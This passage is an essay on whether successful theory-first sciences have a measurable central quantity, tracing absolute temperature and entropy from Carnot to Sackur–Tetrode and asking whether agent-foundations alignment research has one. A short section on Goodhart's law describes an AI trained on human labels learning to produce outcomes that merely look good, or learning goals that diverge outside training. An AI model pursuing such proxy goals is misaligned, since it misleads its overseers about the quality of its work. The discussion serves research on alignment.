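# Measurable central quantities in theory-first science, and whether alignment theory has one

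## What a central quantity is and why it might mark a successful theory

A central quantity is a number that a theory defines and uses in its main laws or limits. Thermodynamics has absolute temperature and entropy. From the temperatures of a boiler and a condenser, an engineer can calculate the most work any engine running between them could get from a given amount of heat. Information theory has channel capacity, the highest rate at which a sender can transmit messages over a noisy line while keeping errors as rare as they like. Both fields could be called theory-first programmes, meaning research that builds a general theory before most of the data or devices it should explain or guide exist. Thermodynamics fits less neatly, because steam engines were at work long before anyone had a theory of them.

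These cases suggest, as a rule of thumb, that successful theory-first programmes give people a number to compute and check, so the lack of one is a reason to worry about a programme. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, because one branch of that field deliberately puts theory first and has not settled on such a number.

That branch is agent foundations, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents, goals and optimization. The Alignment Forum's page *Agent foundations* begins with the question of how a mind can reason about a world too large for it to consider in full. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair asks how anyone could measure objectively whether a system is optimizing, how much, and for what. Altair's test cases for any answer include a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap that keeps water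 in a bottle, a gas at equilibrium, biological evolution and human beings.

Researchers often call the field preparadigmatic. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used "paradigm" to mean a concrete scientific achievement that commits a community to the same rules and standards. Agent foundations has no such achievement yet, and Altair describes confusion as its normal state. Altair works on theory because people may get only one chance to build a powerful AI system safely, and so cannot count on learning from failed prototypes. Experiments have almost no place in the agenda, and Altair writes that running them now would serve only to tick off a scientific virtue. A second essay by Altair, *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, contrasts the field with science, where a theory has to match observations, and with mathematics, where it need only follow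 from its axioms. One reader of the agenda asked, "how would we know if we were making real progress?" Finding a central quantity would be one possible sign.

The precedents people cite in this debate are nearly all successes, and nobody cites the people who puzzled over a problem for ten years and never had anything to show. Altair cites Newton's *Principia* and the Church–Turing thesis, which identifies what a person could work out by following rules with what a simple abstract machine could compute. Another reader, arguing for patience, cites Einstein, who was already puzzling over light at 16 and had nothing ready to show for about ten years.

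Suppose, using invented figures, that history held 10 theory-first successes and 100 failures, and that all 10 successes and 90 of the failures had a central quantity. Programmes with a central quantity would then have succeeded 10 times in 100, hardly better than the overall rate of 10 in 110. Programmes without one would seem bound to fail, with no successes in 10 cases. But if the historian had overlooked a single success without a central quantity, adding it would raise the rate for such programmes to 1 in 11, about the same as for the others. A list of famous successes from physics leaves out both the failures with a central quantity and the successes without one, and we need both counts to judge whether having one marks a successful theory.

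### Whether measurement or theory comes first

The best-known argument for measurement comes from the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, in a lecture on electrical units to the Institution of Civil Engineers in London on 3 May 1883. As Today in Science History quotes him, Kelvin said that people who can measure a thing and express it in numbers know something about it, and that without numbers their knowledge is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind". It might be the beginning of knowledge, but it was scarcely science. The University of Chicago put a shortened version of the quotation on the wall of its Social Science Research Building. *Better measurement, better science* (2015) quotes a corollary from Samuel Arbesman that whatever people can measure, they can also measure incorrectly.

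Kuhn began "The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science" (1961) with that inscription, and argued that fruitful measurement in physics usually presupposes a theory. Part of his argument concerns textbook tables that set predicted values beside measured ones, such as 1.414 beside 1.418, or 1.732 beside 1.725. The figures never match exactly. According to Bloor's close reading of the paper, *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (2016), Kuhn thought that such tables teach students what physicists accept as "reasonable agreement", for which there is no outside standard. What counts as reasonable agreement differs greatly between fields. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, give two of Kuhn's examples: spectroscopists expected the first six or eight digits to match, whereas theorists of stellar magnitudes were often content to be right within a factor of ten.

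Getting numbers good enough for such a table takes theory too. Scientists use laws they have already guessed to refine their instruments and to decide which disturbances to correct for. In Kuhn's example from chemistry, the data on the weights in which elements combine were complicated and inconsistent before John Dalton's atomic theory. Once chemists had the theory, they knew what to look for and adjusted their methods, and their measurements began to agree with it. Kuhn compared this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Theory precedes measurement* (Andrich, 1998) quotes his remark that the road from scientific law to measurement "can rarely be traveled in the reverse direction".

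If Kuhn is right, good numbers tend to come late and out of the theory itself, so lacking one does not by itself count against a young theory. A close match between theory and measurement would also be weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters used the theory to get the match. Kuhn argues that measurement aids discovery mostly through the discrepancies that survive every attempt to remove them. Bokulich and Bocchi give the example of Uranus, whose observed orbit did not fit Newton's theory until astronomers found Neptune. A theory that predicts no numbers cannot be wrong that precisely, so its users have fewer hints about where to look next.

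Kuhn's argument gives agent foundations only limited support. Bloor notes that Kuhn made theory a precondition of measurement, not of experiment in general, and warned against picturing science as purely theory-first. Chemists before Dalton had already made many weighings, though the results confused them.

### Definitions that hold up under pressure

Work in agent foundations gives a separate reason to want exact quantities. John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) starts from a deliberately naive plan in which people label outcomes as good or bad and an AI is trained to bring about the good ones. The plan has two flaws. People will sometimes label a bad outcome "good" because it looks good, so the AI will learn to produce outcomes that look good. The AI may also learn a goal that matches the labels in training but departs from them elsewhere, much as humans, whom evolution selected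 for reproduction, use condoms.

Both flaws seem minor at first but become serious once the system optimizes hard, because of Goodhart's law: when people or machines optimize for a proxy, a stand-in for what someone actually wants, it stops being a good proxy. In a story Wentworth uses to illustrate the law, planners rewarded a Soviet nail factory for the number of nails it made, so it made tiny useless ones. When they rewarded it for total weight instead, it made lumps of steel. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports a similar effect in language models trained against a learned proxy for quality on tasks such as summarization. Training could typically move a model about as far from its starting behaviour as picking the best of 60,000 drafts would before performance on the true objective got worse.

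Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every measure must eventually fail in this way. In his example, engineers building secure equipment fear that stray radio signals will reveal the signals inside it, so they make sure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the internal ones. An eavesdropper still extracts information from it using fourth-order statistics, which correlation does not capture.

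A smaller case shows how this can happen. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the leaked signal be X². The correlation between them is zero, because X and X³ both average to zero. But an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows that X is 0.

Suppose the engineers instead require zero mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another, so the eavesdropper will learn nothing about the internal signals from the radio, whatever statistical method they use. Wentworth calls such a definition a "True Name", a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended however hard anyone optimizes against it. To establish one, researchers would have to show, by proof and experiment, that systems satisfying the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept.

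The example supports exact definitions more directly than it supports numbers. Zero mutual information is the same as statistical independence, a yes-or-no condition that can be defined without measuring information. The number becomes useful when there is a small leak and the engineers need to know how much an eavesdropper could learn. Preventing a leak is also a simpler requirement than giving a system good goals. Wentworth doubts whether human values have a True Name, and would accept a "pointer" from which someone could derive them.

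Even a good definition of the goal might not be enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training does not reliably produce a system that pursues the objective its developers specified, so even a perfect specification would leave a gap between the system they intended and the one they got. Wentworth would presumably reply that goals and optimizers need True Names as well, because researchers who had them could inspect a trained system for unintended goals. A measure of optimization or goal-directedness would matter most for this kind of inspection.

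Wentworth also concedes that people can succeed without a mathematical theory. Markets and reputation produced good nails long before economists could describe either mathematically, and the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key once, was intuitively secure before anyone could prove it. But people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, and Wentworth worries that with powerful AI they might not notice the mistake until too late.

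### Five questions to ask of a quantity

None of these writers gives a checklist, so the five questions below were written for this comparison. They draw on the arguments above, and someone else might reasonably choose others.

1. Does the theory fix the quantity up to a unit? Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, takes measurement to be the estimation of a ratio between a magnitude and a unit, and not every set of numbers supports ratios. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which can scratch which, so a mineral at 8 is harder than one at 4 but not twice as hard. Later tests, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, do allow ratios, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out. In 2000 Michell called psychometrics, the measurement of mental attributes, a pathology of science, on the ground that psychologists assign numbers without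 testing whether the attributes are quantities. A related difficulty arises when a number has no value until someone makes a reference choice, such as a baseline, a set of variables or a boundary around the system. If the theory does not say which choice to make, two careful people can get different answers.

2. Can someone obtain it from a real system? An estimate with a known error is enough. A definition that calls for the probability of every possible future of a brain is not much use to anyone who has only the brain.

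3. Do independent routes agree? In 1929 the Berkeley physicist Raymond Birge compared three measurements of the speed of light, which Bokulich and Bocchi set out. Albert Michelson, using a rotating mirror, had found 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4. Jean Mercier, using electric waves along a wire, had found 299,700, give or take 30. Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey had inferred 299,710, also give or take 30, from the ratio between two electrical units. Birge corrected this last figure to 299,790, give or take 10, which brought it into line with Michelson's. Agreement after a correction is worth something only if the correction has grounds of its own. Here the modern value, 299,792, bears Birge out.

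4. Does it have operational meaning? There should be a law or theorem that says what the number permits or forbids someone to do. The guarantee against the eavesdropper is of this kind. Correlation is easy to compute, but it came with no such guarantee.

5. Has it made a prediction that could have failed? Kuhn's account of Dalton shows why this needs asking separately. If scientists used a theory to decide which measurements to trust, those measurements are a poor test of it. A better test is a result that the theory fixed in advance and that the experimenters could not have tuned.

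The last two questions carry the most weight, because anyone can define a number and most numbers can be computed from something.

### Bits, policies and the 80 per cent mouse

Many proposed measures of optimization and agency are expressed in bits. The improbability of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. An event with probability 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 scores 3. Each further bit halves the probability. The logarithm is convenient because the scores of independent events add. Ten heads in a row from a fair coin have probability 1/1024, which is 10 bits, one for each toss.

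Measuring how improbable a result was requires a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were being optimized. This baseline is a reference choice in the sense of the first question.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It describes what a system does but not what the system wants.

A utility function represents a system's preferences by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. These numbers have no natural zero or unit. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 3. Doubling each number and adding 10 gives 10, 12 and 16, and an agent that maximizes average utility will make the same choices with either set, including choices between gambles. The third outcome has three times the utility of the second on the first scale but only a third more on the other, so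 that ratio is meaningless. Ratios between differences stay the same, since the step from the second outcome to the third is twice the step from the first to the second on both scales. Any measure of agency that starts from utilities has to account for the arbitrary choice of zero and unit.

One small example can carry all these ideas. A mouse stands at a fork. A piece of cheese lies to the left or to the right with equal chance, and the mouse can see where it is. The mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and the other way with probability 0.2. Its policy is this:

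| Where the cheese is | Mouse goes left | Mouse goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A natural utility function gives 1 to reaching the cheese and 0 to missing it, though 30 and 10 would express the same preference. A natural baseline is a mouse that picks a side by coin toss, but another possible one is an idle mouse that stays at the fork and never reaches the cheese.

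The choice of variables matters too. Over many trials the mouse goes left half the time and right half the time, so an observer who records only its turns gets a record that looks like coin tosses. Only someone who also records where the cheese was can see that the mouse tends to go to it. Even then, the observer can't tell from the record whether the mouse wants the cheese. A clockwork toy with a simple cheese detector could have exactly the same policy, and any measure that depends only on the policy must give the toy and the mouse the same score.

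## Thermodynamic temperature, 1824 to 1862

### Which thermometer is right

An ordinary thermometer measures the length of a column of liquid. The maker marks where the liquid stands in melting ice and in boiling water, calls these points 0 and 100, and divides the space between them into equal parts. Thermometers made this way with different liquids must match at 0 and 100, but they differ in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, one filled with alcohol reads 44°C and one filled with water reads 26°C. These figures come from NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the book of the same name by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science.

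To find out which liquid expands evenly, someone would have to compare the length of each liquid's column with the true temperature, which would require a thermometer they already knew to be right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). Scientists use a law to infer a quantity they cannot observe from one they can, but they cannot test the law without knowing both quantities.

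In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to test thermometers without already trusting one, by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. The mixture should settle at the halfway temperature, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. In it, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so De Luc favoured mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. The chemist John Dalton objected in 1808 that such mixtures were of little use until someone had settled whether this was true, which would itself take a reliable thermometer.

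Victor Regnault, who made precise measurements of heat for the French government in the 1840s, reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in ordinary glass read 354.0°C and mercury in crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other up to 340°C, but they could all have been wrong in the same way. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out, Regnault had shown that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, not that they were correct.

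William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), he called the air scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", though one good enough for practical work. He based his own scale on an 1824 theory of steam engines, which he knew only from another author's summary because he had never managed to see the original book.

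### Carnot's argument

In a book published in 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked whether there was any limit to the work people could get from heat, and whether some other substance might do better than steam. Like most of his contemporaries, Carnot took heat to be caloric, a substance whose total amount never changes. On this view, caloric drives a steam engine by falling from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, as falling water drives a mill wheel, and all of the caloric reaches the condenser.

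Any difference in temperature can be made to yield work, so heat that flows straight from a hot body into a colder one is a wasted opportunity. The best possible engine would therefore never bring together two bodies at noticeably different temperatures. Carnot described such an engine on paper. It consists of air in a cylinder with a piston, a hot body A and a cold body B, and it works in four strokes:

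1. The air touches A and expands, drawing in enough heat to stay at A's temperature.
2. Away from A, the air goes on expanding and cools to B's temperature.
3. The air touches B while the piston compresses it, and heat passes into B.
4. Away from B, the piston compresses the air further, until it is back at A's temperature and its original volume.

At any given volume, the air is hotter during expansion than during compression, so it pushes harder on the piston. The engine therefore gives out more work than it takes in. It can also run backwards, using the same net amount of work to move the same amount of heat from B to A. Such an engine is called reversible.

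Suppose, with invented figures, that this engine yields 200 units of work for every 1,000 units of heat that fall from A to B, and that another engine yields 250 from the same heat. Using 200 of those units to drive Carnot's engine backwards would return all the heat to A. Both bodies would be as they were at the start, and 50 units of work would have come from nothing. Carnot dismissed this as perpetual motion. Therefore, no engine working between two given temperatures can produce more work from the same heat than a reversible one.

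The proof applies to any working substance, so a reversible steam engine and a reversible air engine working between the same two bodies must be equally efficient. The efficiency of a reversible engine can therefore depend only on the two bodies' temperatures, a result now known as Carnot's theorem.

### What survived the loss of caloric

In the 1840s James Joule, a Manchester experimenter, found that work could generate heat, for instance through friction in a stirred liquid. In 1848 Thomson still thought that turning heat into work was "probably impossible", though he mentioned Joule's contrary opinion in a footnote. By 1851 Joule had convinced him otherwise. If an engine turns some of its heat into work, less heat reaches the condenser than left the boiler, so heat cannot be an indestructible substance.

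Without caloric, one step of the proof fails. Suppose a reversible engine takes in 1,000 joules of heat, turns 268 into work and passes the other 732 to the cold body, while a rival engine takes in the same amount, turns 300 into work and passes on 700. If 268 joules of the rival's work are used to run the reversible engine backwards, it takes 732 joules from the cold body and delivers 1,000 to the hot one. The hot body is then unchanged, the cold body has lost 32 joules, and 32 joules of work are left over. No energy has been created, so Carnot's objection no longer applies.

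The combined machine also draws heat from a single body and turns all of it into work, which nobody has ever seen happen. A ship with such a machine could cross the ocean on the warmth of the seawater. Carnot's theorem also follows from the axiom that such a machine is impossible, which is one form of the second law of thermodynamics. Thomson credited William Rankine and Rudolf Clausius with important results reached by reasoning like Carnot's, but from a contrary axiom.

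Other parts of the theory were later abandoned. Carnot also used caloric to argue that the more a gas has expanded, the more heat it needs to warm by one degree. Taking the value for air at ordinary pressure as 1, he calculated 1.840 at 1/1024 of an atmosphere and 0.160 at 1,024 atmospheres. He distrusted these extreme figures, but the best experiments of the day also suggested that a gas needs more heat after it expands. In the later theory, the heat needed to warm an ideal gas (one that obeys the simple gas laws exactly) at constant volume does not depend on that volume. Carnot had his own doubts about the accepted theory of heat, and wrote that it did not seem to be "of unquestionable solidity".

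### Thomson's two scales

Carnot's theorem made it possible to compare temperature intervals without relying on the properties of any particular substance. In 1848 Thomson proposed defining the degree so that one unit of heat falling from T to T − 1 through a perfect engine would produce the same work whatever the value of T.

To convert readings from an air thermometer, let μ be the work that a unit of heat yields in falling one degree at the air reading t. Thomson called μ Carnot's coefficient, and it varies with t. A small step dt on the air thermometer is then worth μ dt in work. Adding up the steps, and making the two scales agree at 0 and 100, gives

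new reading = 100 × (sum of μ dt from 0 to t) ÷ (sum of μ dt from 0 to 100).

Thomson used Regnault's measurements on steam to calculate that a unit of heat would yield 232.2 foot-pounds of work in falling from 50°C to 0°C, and 435.7 in falling from 100°C to 0°C. The first figure is 53.3% of the second, so an air-thermometer reading of 50° becomes 53.3° on the 1848 scale. The scale has no lower limit, and Thomson noted that −273° on the air thermometer, where the volume of the air would shrink to nothing, corresponds to infinite cold.

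Once Thomson accepted that engines use up heat, he could define temperature by the heat itself. Let a reversible engine take in heat Q₁ from a hot body and pass on Q₂ to a cooler one. By Carnot's theorem, the ratio Q₂/Q₁ depends only on the two temperatures. Now let a second reversible engine take in that Q₂ and pass on Q₃ to a body that is colder still. Together the two make up one reversible engine between the hottest body and the coldest, so

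Q₃/Q₁ = (Q₂/Q₁) × (Q₃/Q₂).

The left-hand side cannot depend on the temperature of the middle body, so this temperature must cancel out on the right. It cancels in every case only if each temperature can be assigned a number T such that the ratio of the heats equals the ratio of these numbers, Q₂/Q₁ = T₂/T₁. Thomson and Joule adopted this rule as the definition of temperature in *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion* in 1854.

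The work an engine produces is Q₁ − Q₂, so its greatest possible efficiency is 1 − T₂/T₁. Between boiling water at 373 kelvins (K, the modern unit, counted from absolute zero) and melting ice at 273 K, that is 1 − 273/373, or 0.268. The engine can turn at most about 268 of every 1,000 joules it takes in into work, and the rest must go to the cold body.

Both scales give equal work per degree, but under different conditions. The 1854 scale does so if each engine passes its leftover heat to the next, and the 1848 scale does so if every engine receives the same amount of heat. Suppose a third body is at 323 K, halfway between the other two. An engine working between 373 K and 323 K turns 134 of its 1,000 joules into work and passes on 866. A second engine takes in those 866 joules and, working between 323 K and 273 K, turns another 134 into work. If the second engine instead received a fresh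 1,000 joules, it would produce 155 joules of work, so the lower half of the range spans more degrees on the 1848 scale than the upper half.

### From an ideal engine to a real gas

Nobody can build a reversible engine, because pistons rub, cylinders leak heat, and heat will not flow without a difference in temperature. The definition therefore gave no numbers until Thomson found a real system that came close to the ideal and he could measure how far it fell short.

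A gas was the obvious candidate for measuring absolute temperature, and NYU sets out the reasoning. If pressure times volume is proportional to t, the air-thermometer reading counted from the point where the volume would vanish, then a gas expanding at constant temperature from v₀ to v₁ does work W = ct log(v₁/v₀), where c is a constant. This work increases by W/t for each degree on the gas thermometer. In a reversible engine, the work must also increase by Q/T for each degree on the absolute scale, where Q is the heat the gas absorbs and T is the absolute temperature. If the gas turns all of that heat into work, then W = Q, so t and T always rise in the same proportion and the gas thermometer would give absolute temperature.

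The German physician Julius Robert Mayer had assumed that air behaves this way. Joule had tested the idea by letting compressed air rush from one copper vessel into an empty one, both under water, and had found no change in temperature. Thomson and Joule later calculated that the water and copper should have cooled by only 0.003°C, which was too little for Joule to have noticed a departure from Mayer's rule.

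They therefore measured the temperature of the air itself. At a brewery in Salford, a pump forced air through a long copper coil in a water bath and then through a plug of cotton wool or silk, with a thermometer on the far side. The plug smoothed out strong local heating and cooling. When air at eight atmospheres escaped through a small hole instead, a thermometer beside the hole fell by 13°C, but one in a narrowed part of the stream rose by 23°C. Even with the plug, they had to run the pump for an hour and a half or more before the readings settled.

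An ideal gas would leave the plug at the same temperature as it entered. Air came out about 0.26°C cooler for each atmosphere of pressure difference, and carbon dioxide cooled about four and a half times as much. In 1854 Joule and Thomson reported, with little confidence, that hydrogen cooled slightly, but by 1862 better experiments had shown that it warmed slightly. The 1862 results also showed that the gases that cooled did so about twice as much at 0°C as at 100°C.

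From such measurements they could estimate how far an air thermometer differed from the absolute scale. In the comparison that NYU reproduces, the difference is at most about 0.04°C between the freezing and boiling points of water, and about 0.4°C at 300°C. The air thermometer, which Regnault had found to be the most consistent, was therefore also very nearly accurate.

Thomson and Joule kept 100 degrees between melting ice and boiling water, and put melting ice at "probably 273.7", uncertain by two or three tenths of a degree. The modern figure is 273.15 K, so they were wrong by about twice the uncertainty they allowed. A second calculation from the same eight experiments, using Rankine's formula for the behaviour of air, gave about 272.8. The expansion of air with no correction gave 272.85, which happens to be closer to the modern figure than 273.7. The calculations also needed data on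 how air expands and compresses, which Thomson and Joule complained were still very poor. Their experiments established that the corrections were small, but nobody could yet say exactly how large they were.

The measurements were also circular again, because the apparatus used ordinary thermometers. According to NYU, Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier dealt with this in 1887. They wrote the law for a real gas as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where R is a constant and φ is a small correction. They estimated φ from the porous-plug results by treating the ordinary readings as absolute temperatures, then used it to correct the thermometer. They could then repeat the process with the corrected readings.

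Their formula for φ shows why this works. At 40°C and one atmosphere, φ is about 0.0008. A thermometer error of 0.04°C at that point changes φ by less than one part in 2,000, which shifts the corrected temperature by only about a ten-thousandth of a degree. Chang objects that Joule and Thomson stopped after one correction, when they should have shown that the corrections kept shrinking and that different gases led to the same scale. He also holds that there was no "real" temperature for scientists to approach before they had a working procedure. Someone who disagrees would cite the convergence of the gases as evidence, but thermometry can proceed whichever view is right.

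### How far the theory came first

Thermometers and steam engines were in use before this theory existed. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley, whom NYU quotes, complained that each maker marked thermometers by their own standard. Yamamoto, in *Historical Development in the Thought of Thermal Science*, dates James Watt's patent for the separate condenser to 1769, 55 years before Carnot's book. Carnot wrote that people were still trying to improve engines "almost by chance".

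The theory came before much of the data it needed. In 1848 Thomson had to estimate the density of steam from the gas laws, because Regnault had not yet measured it. The porous-plug experiments fit Kuhn's view that good measurement usually presupposes theory, since a cooling of a quarter of a degree mattered mainly to people who knew what it implied for absolute temperature. The label "theory-first" therefore suits absolute temperature much better than the study of heat engines, because Carnot already had working engines and could compare their performance with his limit. Absolute temperature, the central quantity, arrived 24 years after Carnot's theorem and took its modern form 30 years after it.

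### Temperature and the five questions

The 1854 scale fixes temperature up to a choice of unit. In a reversible cycle between two bodies, a body at twice the temperature of the other exchanges twice the heat, so temperature ratios are meaningful. But Thomson and Joule acknowledged that any function of Carnot's coefficient could serve as an absolute temperature, and the 1848 scale was just as independent of particular substances. Physicists therefore had to choose a scale, which they did once for all systems rather than separately for each new engine.

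*Can someone obtain it?* A gas thermometer with small corrections will do, within the range where gas thermometers work.

Carnot used the data he had to check whether independent measurements on different substances agreed. He calculated that 1,000 units of heat falling one degree near the freezing point would produce 1.395 units of work with air and 1.290 with steam. Near 78°C, he found 1.230 with alcohol vapour and 1.212 with steam. In 1849 Thomson compared Regnault's steam data with other people's measurements on several substances. Ether agreed to within 1 per cent and turpentine to within 3, while air differed by about 8 per cent. These results were encouraging, but the older data were too rough for a severe test.

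Temperature does best on operational meaning. Thomson calculated in 1849 that a perfect engine with its boiler at 140°C and its condenser at 30°C would yield 440 foot-pounds of work for each unit of heat. The engine at the Fowey Consols mine in Cornwall had reportedly produced 253, or 57.5 per cent of that limit. An engineer could see from this how much improvement was still possible, and that a hotter boiler would raise the limit. The limit was not enough to decide how to build the engine, and Carnot had warned that fuel economy must often give way to safety, strength and cost.

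*Did it make a prediction that could have failed?* Carnot's theorem did, before anyone had defined the scale. In 1824 Carnot deduced from it that equal volumes of any two gases, at the same temperature and pressure, give out equal heat when compressed by the same amount. Pierre Dulong later proposed the same rule independently, as a probable law based on experiment. Carnot believed in caloric at the time, but Dulong's result is not evidence for caloric, because the prediction follows from the theorem and the gas laws alone. Carnot's mistaken figures for the heat needed to warm a gas did depend on caloric.

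## Entropy, 1850 to 1936

### Heat divided by temperature

Thomson's rule for absolute temperature, Q₂/Q₁ = T₂/T₁, also means that Q₁/T₁ = Q₂/T₂. For example, a reversible engine working between 373 K and 273 K takes in 1,000 joules of heat, turns 268 into work and passes on the other 732. Dividing the heat taken in by 373 K and the heat passed on by 273 K gives 2.68 joules per kelvin in both cases.

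The German physicist Rudolf Clausius built the idea of entropy on this balance. Orphal, in *Rudolph Clausius (1822–1888) and His Concept of Mathematical Physics*, credits him with the first mathematically correct statement of the first law of thermodynamics, in 1850. Under this law, the heat a body absorbs equals the gain in its internal energy plus the work it does. Clausius still needed an equation for the second law.

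A reversible cycle of any shape is equivalent to many narrow Carnot cycles side by side, and heat divided by temperature balances in each of them. Over the whole cycle, therefore, the sum of dQ/T is zero, where dQ is a small amount of heat entering the body (negative if it leaves) and T is the temperature at which it enters. Now suppose that two reversible paths lead from state A to state B. Going out along one and back along the other makes a cycle, so the sum must be the same along both. It depends only on A and B, and it is the change in entropy:

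S(B) − S(A) = sum of dQ/T along any reversible path from A to B.

The heat a gas absorbs in going from one state to another depends on the path it takes, but its change in entropy depends only on the two states. Suppose a mole of an ideal gas made of single atoms doubles its volume, starting and ending at 300 K. If it expands slowly while touching a body at 300 K, it absorbs 1,729 joules, and its entropy rises by 1,729/300, or 5.76 joules per kelvin. It can instead expand slowly with no heat coming in, which cools it to 189 K, and then warm up to 300 K at its new volume. On that path it absorbs only 1,385 joules, but at lower temperatures, and the sum of dQ/T is again 5.76 joules per kelvin.

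According to Pellegrino, Ghibaudi and Cerruti (2015), Clausius put the second law into a formula three years before he introduced entropy, using "disgregation", a quantity that has since disappeared from thermodynamics. In 1865 he made disgregation one of the two parts of a body's entropy, along with a term for the heat in the body. He took the word "entropy" from the Greek for "transformation" and, as Today in Science History quotes him, deliberately made it resemble "energy".

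The entropy change is easy to calculate for melting ice because the temperature stays constant. In a 1936 paper (pages of which appear in UC Santa Barbara lecture slides), the chemists William Giauque and J. W. Stout averaged the best measurements and found that a mole of ice (18 grams) takes 1,435.7 calories to melt, or about 6,006 joules. Dividing that heat by the melting point, which they put at 273.1 K, gives 22.0 joules per kelvin. The water has that much more entropy than the ice had, no matter how the ice was melted.

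### What the second law forbids

Clausius ended his 1865 paper with two laws: the energy of the universe is constant, and its entropy "tends toward a maximum". In practice, the second law means that the total entropy of a system and everything it exchanges heat with cannot fall. One part can lose entropy, as water does when it freezes, if another part gains at least as much.

When a mole of ice at its melting point melts in a room at 293 K, it absorbs 6,006 joules of heat. The ice's entropy rises by 22.0 joules per kelvin and the room's falls by 6,006/293, or 20.5, so total entropy rises by 1.5. In a freezer at 263 K, melting the ice would lower the air's entropy by 22.8 joules per kelvin. Total entropy would fall by 0.8, so the ice stays frozen.

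The same calculation gives Carnot's limit. The impossible rival engine in the last section passed on only 700 of its 1,000 joules. The hot body would lose 2.68 joules per kelvin and the cold one would gain only 2.56. To keep the total from falling, any engine must pass on at least 732 of the 1,000 joules.

Entropy also measures wasted work. If the 1,000 joules flow straight from the hot body to the cold one, the cold body's entropy rises by 3.66 joules per kelvin and total entropy rises by 0.98 joules per kelvin. Multiplying the total rise by the colder temperature, 273 K, gives 268 joules, which is the work a reversible engine would have produced from the same heat.

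### Counting arrangements

Clausius's definition needs only heat and temperature, and would work whether or not matter is made of atoms. In 1877 the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann connected entropy with the number of ways a body's atoms could be arranged. In the form that Max Planck later gave it, the connection is

S = k log W,

where W is the number of microscopic arrangements compatible with what is fixed about the body, the logarithm is the natural one, and k is a constant of nature, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

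A partition keeps four molecules in the left half of a box. If we record only which half each molecule is in, there is one possible arrangement, so W is 1. Removing the partition allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 arrangements, which raises the entropy by k log 16, or 4k log 2. Each additional molecule doubles W and adds k log 2 to the rise, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. (Claude Shannon's entropy for messages uses a logarithm for the same reason.) For a mole of molecules, the rise is R log 2, where R, the gas constant, is k times the number of molecules in a mole. This is 5.76 joules per kelvin, the same as Clausius's sum for a gas that doubles its volume.

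Counting also explains why entropy rises. Of the 16 arrangements, six have two molecules on each side and only one has all four on the left. Four molecules will all be on the left fairly often, but 100 molecules will be there in only about one of every 10³⁰ observations. When a mole of ice melts, W grows by a factor of e raised to the power 1.6 × 10²⁴. On this view, total entropy can fall, but a noticeable fall is too unlikely to expect.

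Many quantities other than entropy also tend to rise, however. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), the American physicist Edwin Jaynes insisted that such a quantity has no bearing on the second law until someone shows that it matches measured entropy. His example was another of Boltzmann's formulas, which uses only the distribution of positions and velocities for a single molecule. It works for an ideal gas, but it leaves out the forces between molecules, so it gives the wrong entropy for any gas in which those forces noticeably affect the pressure or heat capacity. Jaynes showed that k log W does not have this fault.

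The count gave physicists a second way to calculate entropy, but the two methods did not yet share a zero point. Measurements of heat give only differences in entropy between states, whereas a count gives a value for a single state. Walther Nernst's heat theorem of 1906 provided the shared zero. *The third law*, from FAMU-FSU College of Engineering, quotes a later wording, in which a chemically simple and perfectly crystalline body has zero entropy at absolute zero. A count gives the same value, because the atoms then have only one possible arrangement and the logarithm of 1 is 0. An experimenter can therefore cool a substance as far as possible, warm it in small steps, divide the heat added at each step by the temperature, and add up the results. If the theory is right, the total should match the count.

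### Mercury vapour and Planck's constant

Counting the arrangements of a real gas is harder than counting molecules in two halves of a box, because an atom's position and momentum vary continuously. To get a finite number, physicists divide the possible values into cells and count the cells. Classical physics does not fix the size of a cell. Changing the size adds the same constant to the entropy per atom in every state, so it changes the absolute entropy but not the differences in entropy that Clausius defined.

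In 1912 Otto Sackur and the 17-year-old Hugo Tetrode, working separately, proposed that the size of a cell in phase space was Planck's constant, h, for each pair of position and momentum. Grimus (2011), in *On the 100th anniversary of the Sackur–Tetrode equation*, describes this as bold. Planck had introduced h to explain the radiation from hot bodies, and physicists had no obvious reason to expect it in a gas of heavy atoms.

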